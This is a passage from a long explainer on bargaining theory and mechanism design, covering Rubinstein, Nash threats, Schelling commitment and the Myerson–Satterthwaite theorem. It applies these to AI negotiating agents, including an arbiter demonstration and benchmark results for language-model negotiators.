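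These steps assume that each party makes the same offer whenever its turn comes. The economists Avner Shaked and John Sutton proved that no other subgame-perfect equilibrium exists. Let *m* be the least the seller could get as proposer in any equilibrium, and *M* the most the buyer could get as proposer. The buyer accepts anything above δ₂*M*, so *m* is at least 1 − δ₂*M*. When the buyer proposes, the seller can refuse and get at least *m* in the next round, so *M* is at most 1 − δ₁*m*. Together, these bounds imply that *m* is at least the *x* above. Swapping "least" and "most" in the argument shows that the most the seller could get as proposer is at most *x*. The parties agree on the first offer because waiting would shrink what they have to divide.

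The result doesn't extend to three parties. Binmore and colleagues describe an example of Shaked's in which three players take turns proposing a division, which takes effect only if both of the others accept. If everyone's discount factor is at least one half, any division can be an equilibrium.

### Why frequent offers lead back to Nash

If the parties can reply faster, a deal loses less value with each turn, and going first matters less. In the example with discount factors of 0.95 and 0.90, shortening the turns moves the seller's share towards 0.67, whoever starts. This limit depends only on how quickly each party's valuation falls over time.

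*The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) connects this game to Nash's axioms. Besides impatience, it studies another reason to agree, the risk that talks will break down. Suppose Ana and Ben don't mind waiting, but after each refusal there is a 10% chance that the rental firm rents the machine to someone else. Each offers the other 90% of what the other would get as the next proposer. Ana proposes (52.6, 23.7) and Ben proposes (47.4, 26.3).

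Both proposals have the same product of gains, about 1,247, because moving from Ben's proposal to Ana's divides Ana's utility by 0.9 and multiplies Ben's by 0.9. If the risk falls to 1%, the proposals move to about (50.3, 24.9) and (49.7, 25.1). As the risk approaches zero, they converge on the Nash solution, (50, 25), where the product is largest.

When impatience drives the agreement, the limit is a weighted version of Nash's solution that favours the more patient party. So the symmetry axiom here amounts to assuming equal patience or a shared risk of breakdown. The disagreement point also depends on the source of the pressure to agree. It is what the parties would get after a breakdown if the danger is a sudden breakdown, or what they receive during the talks if the danger is endless delay.

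### When a better fallback changes the deal

Another machine worth 20 units to Ana moves Nash's solution to (60, 20) only if those 20 units are her disagreement payoff. Whether they are depends on how she can use the machine.

If Ana can run her alternative while she negotiates with Ben, delay hurts her less and she can hold out for more. If she must end the talks for good to use it, it is an *outside option*. Ben can ignore a threat to leave for an outside option worth 20 units, because Ana expects 50 from the deal, so the deal stays at (50, 25). If her outside option were worth 70, Ben would have to offer her 70, leaving himself 15, but he would not have to offer more.

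In a pay dispute, the disagreement payoffs are what the firm and the workers receive during a strike. The wage a worker could earn elsewhere matters only if it exceeds what the worker would get by staying and bargaining.

Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, found that this prediction performed well compared with the usual method of treating the outside option as the disagreement payoff. The prediction also resembles the deal-me-out pattern that Navarro and Veszteg later observed.

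Other evidence is less favourable to the theory. Kahn and Murnighan (1993), in *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, varied discount factors, outside options, the chance of termination and who moved first. The results largely refuted the theory's predictions, and outcomes were often inefficient. Players without an outside option demanded more than predicted. Behaviour did vary with the predictions, though, so the theory was better at indicating who would gain from a change than at forecasting the split. Backus, Blake and Larsen found similarly mixed results in more than 25 million eBay listings with back-and-forth bargaining. Stronger parties typically did better, but many offers split the difference between the two sides' current positions.

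The prediction above also depends on when a party can leave. It assumes that Ana can walk out only after refusing an offer from Ben, which gives him a last chance to keep her. If she can leave as soon as he refuses her offer, as on a telephone call, she can present that offer as final. Shaked showed that this version has several equilibria, and Ben believes the ultimatum in only some of them.

### Threats

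In Nash's 1953 model of threats, both parties first commit to what they will do if the talks fail. They then play the demand game with slight uncertainty about which demands are compatible. The resulting deal is the Nash bargaining solution, with the threats as the disagreement point.

For Ana and Ben, each unit added to Ana's disagreement payoff raises her share by half a unit, and each unit taken from Ben's disagreement payoff raises her share by a whole unit. She can therefore gain by threatening something that would hurt her too. Suppose she could start a price war that would lower her payoff by 10 units and Ben's by 20, and he could bring a lawsuit that would lower hers by 30 and his by 5.

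| Ana's threat | Ben's threat | Payoffs if talks fail (Ana, Ben) | Deal (Ana, Ben) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0, 0 | 50, 25 |
| Price war | None | −10, −20 | 65, 17.5 |
| None | Lawsuit | −30, −5 | 40, 30 |
| Price war | Lawsuit | −40, −25 | 55, 22.5 |

Each side does better by making its threat, whatever the other does, so both do. They settle at (55, 22.5), and nobody starts a price war or a lawsuit. But they now have much more to lose if a misunderstanding ends the talks.

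Nash proved that all equilibria of his threat game lead to the same deal. Better terms for one party always mean worse terms for the other, so choosing threats is a game of pure conflict, even though both parties can gain from reaching a deal.

The weak point in Nash's model is the assumption that threats are binding. Once the talks had failed, Ana would rather not pay 10 units for a price war, and Ben knows it. *Strategic bargaining in the variable threat game* (Houba and Bolt, 1997) rebuilds the model with alternating offers, both with and without commitment to threats, and gets different results from Nash's unless further assumptions are added. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* (Busch and Wen, 1995) lets the parties' actions determine their payoffs in each period without agreement, and shows that Rubinstein's single prediction can give way to many. *A Dynamic Reinterpretation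 of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (Abreu and Pearce, 2015) is more favourable to Nash. It develops a suggestion he made but did not pursue, and applies it to parties who interact repeatedly and can sign contracts, where enforcing threats is much less of a problem.

### Winning by binding oneself

The economist Thomas Schelling thought such commitments were central to bargaining. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) argued that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". The essay became a chapter of his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*. He later recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he had seen the idea at work in foreign-aid and military negotiations before he wrote about it.

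His main example is a buyer who values a house at $20,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he loses $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, so he won't pay it. If he offers $16,000, a seller who prefers that price to no sale has to accept it.

A delegate can serve the same purpose. Suppose a board authorises an agent to pay up to $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months. The agent's lack of authority is then an advantage, because the agent cannot concede. Union leaders do something similar when they stir up their members before wage talks, so that the leaders would lose their positions if they accepted less. A delegate may also have incentives that its principal lacks. An insurance company can threaten to go to court more convincingly than a private driver can, because it has a reputation to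 protect in later accidents.

The tactic works only if the other side can see the commitment and cannot undo it. In the house example, the seller might pay the third party a small sum to cancel the bet. The other side may also offer a new interpretation of the commitment that lets the committed side concede without embarrassment.

Limited authority can protect a principal too. If a country's representatives may discuss only tariffs on cheese and cars, the other side cannot easily extract concessions by threatening to raise some other tariff.

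But both sides can use these tactics. Schelling imagined two people who bargain by letter and are bound as soon as they sign. If each signs a tough final offer before the other's letter arrives, there is no sale. Simultaneous commitment thus brings back the demand game, with all its equilibria. According to Binmore and colleagues, Vincent Crawford studied a version in 1982 in which the parties can back down but don't know in advance how much they will lose by doing so. Deadlock can occur, and increasing the loss from backing down does not necessarily make it less likely.

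### When the bargainers are programs

Two programs can finish a negotiation in seconds, so their principals may lose almost nothing by taking another turn. Rubinstein's formula, taken literally, still gives a precise division. If the surplus loses one millionth of its value to the seller each turn and two millionths of its value to the buyer, the seller gets two thirds. In a version with fixed costs, if each turn costs the seller one cent in computing and the buyer two cents, the seller, moving first, gets the whole $40. Such tiny differences seem unlikely to decide a real sale.

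Restricting prices to whole cents weakens the prediction further. When a turn of delay costs less than one cent, a party that expects $15 next turn would rather wait than accept $14.99 now. The same is true of any other amount it might expect, so every division can be an equilibrium again. For a $40 surplus, this happens once both discount factors exceed 0.99975. Binmore and colleagues thought in 1989 that bargainers usually treat money as divisible into finer steps than time, but fast software may well reverse this.

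Platforms usually have to stop the exchange, and the stopping rule can replace impatience as the source of bargaining power. If the parties alternate offers up to a known limit, whoever makes the last offer is playing the ultimatum game and would get everything that remains. Working backwards from that turn gives the first proposer's share.

| Turn limit | Each turn of delay costs 5% | Each turn of delay costs 0.01% |
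|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 5% | 0.01% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 99.99% |
| 10 | 20.6% | 0.05% |
| 11 | 80.5% | 99.95% |
| 100 | 51.0% | 0.5% |
| None | 51.3% | 50.0% |

If delay barely reduces the value of a deal, the party that makes the last offer gets almost everything, even after 99 earlier turns. A designer who raises the limit from 10 turns to 11 changes who makes that offer, and so moves nearly the whole surplus from one side to the other. A distant limit hardly matters when delay greatly reduces the deal's value.

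Outside options limit this advantage, since a party will reject any final offer worth less than what it could get by leaving. *Finite horizon bargaining with outside options and threat points* (Sloof, 2004) found that when talks have a fixed last round, the threat to delay weakens over time. The threat to delay typically determines the offers in early rounds, while the threat to leave determines those in later rounds.

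A platform could avoid giving either side the final offer by closing the talks at random. If each refusal carries a 1% chance of closure and delay is otherwise harmless, the first proposer gets about 50.3%. This is the breakdown model again, with the platform supplying the risk. The platform would have to be willing to end some negotiations that could still have succeeded, or the risk would be another empty threat.

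In another protocol, both programs post offers simultaneously in each round and may never retract a concession. The talks fail if both stand firm in the same round. A minimum concession size guarantees that the process ends, but Gerding and colleagues point out that if both programs plan to concede in the same round, either would do better by standing firm. If each tosses a coin to decide instead, both stand firm a quarter of the time and lose the deal.

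Rubinstein's model also assumes unlimited reasoning and full knowledge of the other party's preferences. The assumption of unlimited reasoning may matter less than it seems to. Gerding and colleagues report an evolutionary study of simple bargaining programs that did not know each other's preferences. When two strategies had equal payoffs, the study favoured the simpler one. The stable strategies led to immediate agreement, with shares between those the two players get in Rubinstein's game. However, evolution had already adapted these programs to each other, and a newly deployed sales agent may not be adapted to the parties it bargains with.

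Schelling's tactic is easy to copy in software. A buyer can instruct a delegate never to pay more than $65 for the desk and then stay out of reach until the talks close. The tactic works only if the seller believes that the limit exists and that the buyer won't start a new delegate with a higher one. Whether programs can prove such things to each other is a separate problem. If the seller has likewise fixed a minimum of $95, both delegates will follow their instructions, there will be no sale, and the $40 surplus will be lost.

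## Can any procedure secure every worthwhile deal when the parties hide their limits?

In Rubinstein's model, the buyer and seller agree at once because each knows what the other will accept. Real bargainers usually don't know this, and each has a reason to exaggerate. This is how the buyer and seller of the desk could lose a worthwhile sale when they wrote down secret prices.

A well-designed mechanism might remove the parties' reason to exaggerate. In the early 1980s, economists worked out how much any mechanism can achieve, whether people or software run it.

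### Why it is enough to study honest mechanisms

The parties could exchange sealed prices, take turns making offers or talk to a mediator. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) analyzes all such procedures at once using a result called the *revelation principle*.

When limits are hidden, an equilibrium must specify what each party would do for every limit it might have. By the revelation principle, any equilibrium of any bargaining game has the same outcomes as some incentive compatible mechanism in which the parties report their limits.

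To build an honest version of a bargaining game, a coordinator asks each party for its limit in confidence, works out what that party would have done in the original game, and carries out the result. Suppose that in a sealed-price game, a seller whose limit for a desk is $60 writes $65, and a buyer whose limit is $100 writes $75. In the honest version, they tell the coordinator $60 and $100, and the coordinator enters $65 and $75 for them and sells the desk at $70. The parties can be honest because the coordinator exaggerates for them. If the seller could gain by reporting $70 instead, the seller could also have gained in the original game by acting like someone with a limit of $70, but the seller was already doing as well as possible in that game.

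So if no honest mechanism can secure every worthwhile deal, no other procedure can either. But the principle doesn't make honest mechanisms practical, because the coordinator needs the parties' trust and has to know how they would have played the original game.

### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

Myerson and Satterthwaite consider one seller, one buyer and a single object that cannot be divided. Each party knows its own value for the object (its reservation value) and treats the other's value as a random draw. The two draws are independent, and each can land anywhere in some range, with no gaps. The parties don't mind risk, and an extra dollar is worth the same to them whether or not they end up with the object. If the seller's range and the buyer's range overlap, no mechanism has all four of these properties:

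- Efficiency: the buyer gets the object whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does, and never otherwise.
- Incentive compatibility: each party does best by reporting its true value if the other does so.
- Voluntary participation: each party, knowing its own value, expects not to lose by taking part.
- No subsidy: the seller receives exactly what the buyer pays.

The participation condition is essential. Myerson and Satterthwaite note that Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet had already found mechanisms with the other three properties, but some people would expect to lose by taking part.

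The impossibility arises because a procedure has to pay the parties to be honest. Suppose the seller's value and the buyer's value for a desk are each equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $100. Economists call this a *uniform* distribution and usually write the range as [0, 1], where 1 stands for $100.

1. A buyer who values the desk at $61 could pretend to value it at $60. This buyer would get the desk just as often and pay just as much as a $60 buyer, but the desk would be worth $1 more each time. To keep the $61 buyer honest, the mechanism must leave them at least that much better off than the $60 buyer. So each extra dollar of value raises a buyer's expected gain by one dollar times their chance of getting the desk.
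2. If trade is efficient, a buyer with value *v* on the [0, 1] scale gets the desk whenever the seller's value is lower, which has probability *v*. Adding up the increases from 0 to *v* gives an expected gain of at least *v*²/2. The average over all buyers is 1/6.
3. The same reasoning gives sellers an average of at least 1/6.
4. The parties must therefore receive 1/3 between them. But trade is worthwhile only half the time, and the average difference in values is then 1/3, so trade creates only 1/6.

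An outside party would have to supply the missing 1/6, or $16.67 per meeting. For other distributions, the smallest subsidy is the integral of *F*_S(*t*)(1 − *F*_B(*t*)) over the overlap between the two ranges, where *F*_S(*t*) is the chance that the seller's value is below *t* and *F*_B(*t*) is the chance that the buyer's value is below *t*. The subsidy is positive whenever the ranges overlap. Charging a fee on some sales to pay for others cannot replace it, because there is still a shortfall on average across all sales.

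The theorem applies only when the parties are unsure whether trade is worthwhile. If everyone knows that the seller's limit is below $70 and the buyer's is above $90, a fixed price of $80 secures the deal every time. A fixed price can also work when the possible values have gaps between them. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's example, the seller's value is either 1 or 4, the buyer's is either 0 or 3, and a fixed price of 2 secures the only worthwhile trade. Adding even a small chance of every value in between makes full efficiency impossible again.

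### What splitting the difference costs

Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, analysed the secret-price procedure, also called the split-the-difference *double auction*. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the price halfway between the two.

With values uniform between $0 and $100, in one equilibrium both parties follow straight-line rules. A seller writes two thirds of their value plus $25, and a buyer writes two thirds of their value plus $8.33. A buyer who values the desk at $100 therefore writes $75. Sellers' prices are spread evenly from $25 to about $92. If this buyer offered a dollar more, they would also trade with sellers asking between $75 and $76, gaining about $25 from each. But they would pay 50 cents more to sellers asking between $25 and $75. There are 50 times as many of these sellers, so the extra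 payments cancel the gain.

Because both sides exaggerate, they trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least $25. A seller with a value of $60 asks for $65 and a buyer with a value of $80 offers $61.67, so they lose a sale worth $20. The average gain is 9/64 on the [0, 1] scale, or $14.06, about 84% of the maximum. The auction loses 44% of the worthwhile sales, but these are the ones with the smallest gains.

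Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no voluntary procedure without a subsidy can do better on average for these uniform values. They also worked out what a profit-maximizing broker would do if the parties could trade only through it.

| Procedure | When the desk is sold | Chance of a sale | Average total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient trade (with a subsidy) | Buyer's value is higher | 50% | $16.67 |
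| Double auction, straight-line equilibrium | Buyer's value is at least $25 higher | 28% | $14.06 |
| Fixed price of $50 | Seller's value is below $50 and buyer's is above | 25% | $12.50 |
| Profit-seeking broker | Buyer's value is at least $50 higher | 12.5% | $8.33 |

The broker keeps half of the $8.33, so the buyer and seller gain only $4.17 between them. An AI marketplace that controlled access to both sides and kept the difference between their prices would have the same reason to restrict trade.

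A fixed price does well for such a simple rule. The parties only say yes or no, and neither has to guess the other's strategy. The double auction yields the extra $1.56 only if both sides settle on the right equilibrium, and it has much worse ones. For example, if sellers always write $100 and buyers always write $0, neither can gain by changing, and nobody trades.

There is some evidence that people find the better equilibrium. *Strategic Play and Adaptive Learning in the Sealed-Bid Bargaining Mechanism* (1998) reports two experiments in which people played 50 rounds of this auction. Individual buyers' and sellers' prices agreed well with Chatterjee and Samuelson's solution, but these players had many rounds to practise, unlike someone who sells one house.

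The honest version of the auction avoids the need for practice, but it requires the coordinator to refuse some worthwhile sales. If the seller reports $60 and the buyer reports $80, a sale would create $20 of value, yet the coordinator must refuse it. If the parties expected the coordinator to allow such sales, they would again have a reason to misreport. Software may be better than a person at sticking to this rule, but it can't stop the buyer and seller from negotiating afterwards.

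### A coded arbiter for AI agents

Cognizant's *A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (2026) describes a demonstration in which AI agents look for a trip and compare providers on people's behalf, but a fixed program, which Cognizant calls an arbiter, sets the binding price. Its author, Babak Hodjat, the technology company's chief AI officer, argues that language models are too unpredictable to trust with money, and often too kind and trusting.

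The buyer's side records what it wants and a private spending ceiling. Code on each seller's side submits a private minimum price, or floor, without letting a language model choose the number. The arbiter sets a cap at the lower of the buyer's ceiling and the catalogue price. If the seller's floor is at or below the cap, the arbiter offers a price halfway between them. Otherwise there is no agreement. The buyer must approve an offer before any money moves, so the arbiter is closer to a mediator than to an arbitrator.

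In Cognizant's example, a travel package has a catalogue price of $1,050, the seller's floor is $910 and the buyer's ceiling is $1,000. The arbiter sets the price at $955. Cognizant correctly describes this as the Nash solution for parties with equal weight whose utility is proportional to money, so it is a reasonable way to divide the $90 surplus if both stated limits are true.

But the price rule is essentially the double auction's, with the catalogue price as a cap. A buyer who reports a ceiling of $930 instead of $1,000 pays $920 instead of $955. The table shows the result of this lie for different seller floors, assuming the seller reports honestly.

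| Seller's true floor | Buyer's gain after reporting $1,000 | Buyer's gain after reporting $930 |
|---|---|---|
| $850 | $75 | $110 |
| $910 | $45 | $80 |
| $940 | $30 | No deal |
| $990 | $5 | No deal |

The lie gains the buyer an extra $35 whenever the floor is $930 or less, and loses the deal whenever the floor is between $930 and $1,000. Suppose the buyer thinks that every floor from $800 to $1,000 is equally likely. The lie then prevents a worthwhile deal 35% of the time, but it still raises the buyer's average gain from $50 to about $67, because the lost deals are those that would have gained the buyer the least.

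The seller has the same temptation. If the buyer honestly reports a ceiling of $1,000, the seller can raise the price from $955 to $985 by reporting a floor of $970. But if the buyer reports $930 and the seller reports $970, the arbiter finds no agreement, and the parties lose a surplus of $90.

Cognizant acknowledges that its rule does not guarantee truthful bidding. Its safeguards stop the AI agents from inventing numbers, but the consumer still chooses the ceiling and the seller's programmers choose the floor. The company also warns that the final price can reveal private limits. In its example, a buyer who knows the rule, the catalogue price and their own ceiling can calculate the floor, since 2 × $955 − $1,000 = $910. Unless the marketplace prevents it, the buyer could then decline the offer and get the package for $910 by submitting that amount as a new ceiling.

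No formula could make the arbiter fully efficient if the ranges of possible limits overlap and the theorem's other conditions hold. The arbiter could still be useful because it prevents mistaken purchases, applies the same rule to everyone and creates a record that people can check. Cognizant adds that a real system would need an outside operator that both sides trust, which could become a bottleneck.

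### What would relax the limit

The simplest way to secure every worthwhile deal is with a subsidy. A sponsor could charge the buyer the seller's reported value and pay the seller the buyer's reported value. If the seller reports $60 and the buyer reports $80, the buyer pays $60, the seller receives $80, and the sponsor covers the $20 difference. Neither party's report affects its own price, so both do best to report honestly.

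In the uniform example, the sponsor would pay $16.67 per meeting to raise the total gain by $2.60 over the double auction. The rest would be a transfer to the traders. Fraud would also be easy, because a person who controlled both a buying agent and a selling agent could report a buyer's limit of $100 and a seller's limit of $0, collect $100 from the sponsor, and repeat this thousands of times. AI makes such agents cheaper to create, but the sponsor would still have to fund the payments.

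*Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* (Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer, 1987) studies partners who each own part of an asset and want one of them to take all of it. If the partners' values are independent draws from the same distribution and their shares are equal, some voluntary mechanism always gives the asset to the partner who values it most, without outside money. If one partner owns everything, no such mechanism exists, however many possible buyers there are.

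The difference arises because the partners don't know which of them will sell. A sole owner always wants to exaggerate the asset's value to raise the price. A half-owner might end up selling, which is a reason to exaggerate the value, or buying, which is a reason to understate it. For a partner who is equally likely to buy and sell, these incentives cancel out, so the mechanism doesn't need to pay that partner to be honest.

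Suppose Ana and Ben each own half of a laser cutter, and each one's value for the whole machine is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $12,000. They submit sealed bids. The higher bidder keeps the machine and pays the other partner half the average of the two bids. In equilibrium, each bids two thirds of their value plus $2,000. If Ana values the machine at $9,000 and Ben values it at $6,000, they bid $8,000 and $6,000, and Ana pays Ben $3,500. Ana ends up with a machine worth $5,500 to her after the payment, compared with $4,500 for her half share, and Ben gets $3,500 for a half share he values at $3,000. Ana doesn't bid her true value, but because both partners use the same bidding rule, the one with the higher value always gets the machine.

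The shares don't have to be equal. With two partners and uniform values, efficient dissolution is possible if the squares of their shares add up to no more than two thirds, so the larger share can be as high as about 79%. The sealed-bid auction above works only if the larger share is at most 57.7%, because it treats both partners as half-owners. Above that, the larger shareholder needs a side payment before the bidding to make taking part worthwhile. The correct side payment depends on the distribution of values, which the organiser may not know.

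Cramton and colleagues criticise a common clause in partnership agreements, under which one partner names a price and the other chooses whether to buy or sell at it. The partner who names the price usually won't name their true value, so the asset can go to the partner who values it less. They also criticise allocating licences by lottery, because a lottery creates a sole owner, which makes efficient trade impossible even if the winner may resell.

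AI cannot make one person's desk jointly owned, but the designer of a system in which agents share new resources, such as machine time, can choose their starting claims. Giving each agent an equal claim and then letting them bid avoids a problem that arises if one agent starts with the whole resource.

More traders also help. In a market with many buyers and sellers, one trader's report seldom changes the price, so lying gains little and may lose a sale. Cramton and colleagues cite a calculation by Gresik and Satterthwaite for uniformly distributed values, in which a market with six traders on each side achieves 99.31% of the possible gains. This is probably the easiest condition for AI to create, because software can contact dozens of sellers at almost no cost. In Cognizant's demonstration, software already requests offers from three travel companies. But adding traders isn't possible in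 a divorce settlement or a border dispute, where the parties have nobody else to deal with.

*Verifiable disclosure* addresses the problem more directly by relaxing the theorem's assumption that a party can claim any value in its range. If the desk's seller can show the dealer's written offer of $60, the arbiter has evidence of the seller's fallback and less need to reward honesty. Proof by some parties can also put pressure on others. If buyers with low ceilings can prove them, sellers will suspect that buyers who offer no proof have high ceilings.

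AI delegates might make such proof easier, since an arbiter can inspect a program's instructions but not a person's mind. However, the arbiter would learn only what the principal told the delegate. A buyer who would pay $1,000 can instruct the delegate to pay no more than $930, and the arbiter will correctly confirm that the delegate has that limit. Proving the principal's true limit would require other evidence, such as rival offers or financial records, which many people would not want to hand over. A program might at least be able to make its disclosure of such evidence conditional on the other side's program doing the same, but this requires a form of commitment.

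Garratt and Pycia also challenge the assumption about risk and money. In *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, they show that two parties with hidden values can trade efficiently if they dislike risk enough, if their wealth affects their choices enough, or if private information has only a limited effect on their utility. They argue that realistic levels of risk aversion can allow efficient trade even when the parties know quite different things. This result may be more useful for a family selling its house than for a company's sales agent, because a company that makes thousands of small deals cares mostly about its average profit, which is close to what Myerson and Satterthwaite assumed.

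### Lies about goals

Computer scientists took up the same problem for programs that trade favours instead of money. In *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains*, Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996) looked for negotiation rules that would lead different designers, each acting only in their own interest, to build well-behaved programs. They wanted agreements that waste nothing and strategies that no designer has a reason to abandon. They also preferred simple rules that treat the programs alike and don't need a central decision-maker.

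They thought game theory suited computers better than people because a conventional program follows a complete plan fixed in advance, which a person seldom does. This reasoning fits today's language-model agents less well, since their designers cannot fully predict their behavior.

In the simplest negotiations in this work, agents divide a list of errands. Two delivery robots, for example, might swap letters so that both have shorter routes. A robot could hide one of its letters to seem less busy and get a lighter share of the work. But it would then have to deliver the hidden letter itself, and under suitable rules this removes the benefit of lying.

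Agents can benefit from lying more easily when one agent's actions can achieve another's goal by accident. If a man wants the car out of the garage and his wife is about to drive it to a baseball game, he gets what he wants without asking. Zlotkin and Rosenschein, in *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, show how an agent can exploit this.

In one example, two robots rearrange blocks on a table. Picking up or putting down a block counts as one operation. Robot 1's goal is to have the black block on a grey block in the second position, and Robot 2's goal is to have the white block on a grey block in the first position. Either robot would need 8 operations to reach its goal alone. Together they can achieve both goals with 8 operations if one robot does 2 and the other does 6. They toss a coin to decide which robot does 2, so each does 4 operations on average, 4 fewer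 than it would alone.

Now suppose Robot 1 claims it wants the black block on *any* block in the second position. It could achieve this false goal alone with 2 operations, so it would refuse any deal that required it to do more. In the only deal left, Robot 1 does 2 operations and Robot 2 does 6.

| | Robot 1 saves | Robot 2 saves |
|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | 4 | 4 |
| Robot 1 lies about its goal | 6 | 2 |

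Robot 1 still achieves its true goal, because the only arrangement that satisfies both Robot 2's goal and the false goal also satisfies the true one. The lie shifts work onto Robot 2 without adding to the total, since the robots save 8 operations between them either way. However, Robot 1 needs to know a lot about Robot 2's goal, because a badly chosen lie could produce an arrangement that Robot 1 doesn't want.

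An AI agent could use the same tactic in an ordinary negotiation. Suppose two firms share the cost of software that both need. One firm's agent could claim that a basic version would be enough, knowing that the other firm will insist on the full version. The first firm would then get the full version for a small share of the cost. Zlotkin and Rosenschein could not construct a mechanism that makes honesty the best strategy in this setting when goals are hidden.

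They also studied robots that know each other's goals but not how much work each goal is worth to the other. Suppose each of two robots would need 8 operations to reach its goal alone, but together they could reach both goals in 8 operations total. Each robot's goal is worth 6 operations to it. Neither would act alone, but if the robots split the work equally, each does 4 operations and gains 2.

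Zlotkin and Rosenschein compared two rules for this case. Under the strict rule, the negotiation ends if both robots declare that their goals are worth less than the operations needed to achieve them alone. Two honest robots would each declare 6 and lose a good deal. The tolerant rule lets them continue, so honest robots reach the deal. But if one robot expects the other to declare 6, it can declare 2, do only 2 operations and gain 4. If both declare 2, their total of 4 is less than the 8 operations required, and neither robot achieves its goal.

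## How well do language models bargain?

Unlike Zlotkin and Rosenschein's robots, a language model has no bargaining strategy fixed in advance. A company trains the model on a huge amount of text, then trains it further to give helpful answers. The principal adds written instructions, called a *prompt*. To learn how the agent bargains, researchers have to let it bargain many times and score the results.

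### Why deal rate misleads

The simplest score is the *deal rate*, the share of negotiations that end in agreement, but it doesn't measure how good the deals are. Suppose an agent is selling desks at a minimum of $60 to buyers who would each pay up to $100. If it accepts any offer above its minimum, it closes every sale, perhaps at $61. An agent that holds out for $85 and loses one sale in five averages $20 per buyer above the minimum, instead of $1. If a buyer would pay at most $50, a good agent shouldn't make the sale.

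A better score is the agent's average share of the surplus, with failed negotiations counted as zero. The tougher agent gets $25 of the $40 surplus, or 62.5%, in the 80% of sales it closes, so its average share is 50%. Reporting the closing rate and the share per closed sale separately shows whether an agent loses money by missing deals or by accepting poor terms.

Researchers also measure how much surplus the two sides create together. This matters when they can trade concessions on several issues, or when delay shrinks what they have to divide.

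None of these scores measures how well an agent could have done. An agent that won 40% of the surplus may have played perfectly against an opponent who would never have conceded more. Some researchers therefore compare agents with an equilibrium, or with the best possible strategy against a known opponent.

Even counting deals can be difficult when agents write in ordinary language. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) used a program to identify agreements in negotiation transcripts from agents built on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. An early version of the program found agreements in 70% of negotiations. A corrected version found them in 90% of a new batch of 30, and when the researchers read the other three transcripts, they found that two of those negotiations had also ended in agreement.

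### Strategies written by hand

Programs negotiated with each other long before language models did. In 1998, Peyman Faratin, Carles Sierra and Nicholas Jennings described formulas that set each offer according to the time left and the opponent's behaviour. The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition later pitted hand-coded strategies against each other, and Albayaydh and Zhao credit it with establishing the head-to-head tests that researchers now run on language models. In a typical rule, a buyer starts at a low price and, after a fraction *t* of the available time, has moved a fraction *t*^*k* of the way to its limit. If the buyer starts at $60 and has a limit of $100, its offer at half time is $61.25 with *k* = 5 and $94.82 with *k* = 1/5. Such a rule is easy to inspect, but it can't interpret a message written in ordinary language.

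### A simulated opponent

Most bargaining tests of language models set one model against another, so either could have caused a bad result. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, avoided this problem with TERMS-Bench, in which every model haggles over a price with the same simulated opponent. The simulation randomly draws the opponent's hidden limit, degree of urgency and conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance. Fixed probabilities then determine when the opponent accepts, makes a counteroffer or leaves. A language model words the opponent's moves but cannot change them.

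The researchers ran 13 models through 1,800 negotiations each, a third of which had no price that both sides could accept. They included GPT-4o-mini, OpenAI's small model from July 2024, for comparison. The other 12 included leading models of spring 2026. They also tested simple rules that move each offer a fixed percentage of the remaining distance to the limit.

| Agent | Possible deals closed | Share of surplus in closed deals | Average share of surplus |
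|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69.9% | 69.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 72.1% | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 61.1% | 60.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 53.5% | 53.1% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52.3% | 52.2% |
| Rule that concedes 30% | 99.9% | 38.7% | 38.7% |
| Rule that concedes 1% | 92.2% | 29.6% | 27.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 36.3% | 18.9% |

The other seven models (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemma 4 31B, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus, Grok 4.20 and Kimi K2.6) got average shares between 59.7% and 66.0%. Doubao closed the most deals of any model but got the second-lowest share. GPT-4o-mini did worse than a rule that fits in one line of code, but all the newer models beat that rule comfortably.

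When no deal could meet both sides' limits, 12 of the 13 models never agreed to one, and Qwen3.6-Plus did so 0.17% of the time. The differences in the table therefore come from how well the models bargained within their limits.

Zhang and colleagues also calculated the best strategy for someone who knows exactly how the simulation works. Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.1 earned about 76% and 77% of what that strategy would. To find out what the models were missing, the researchers first gave them the exact probabilities of the opponent's possible traits, given its moves so far, and then revealed the traits themselves.

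Telling Claude Opus 4.7 the probabilities of an opponent's possible traits closed just 1% of the gap to the best strategy, while telling it the actual traits more than closed the rest. For GPT-4o-mini, even knowing the actual traits hardly helped, and 98% of its gap remained. Claude could evidently take advantage of a seller if it knew the seller's limit was $60, but it did scarcely better than before when told only how likely each possible limit was. The leading models' estimates of the opponent's traits were also no more accurate after ten rounds of talks than at the start, and some got worse.

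All 13 models got a smaller share of the surplus in versions of the simulation where the opponent sent friendly or threatening messages. The drop ranged from 0.9 to 6.3 percentage points, although for four models it was within the range of chance. The messages gave honest clues to the opponent's stance, so they should have helped the models. Zhang and colleagues think that warm messages led the models to concede too much and that pressure made them erratic.

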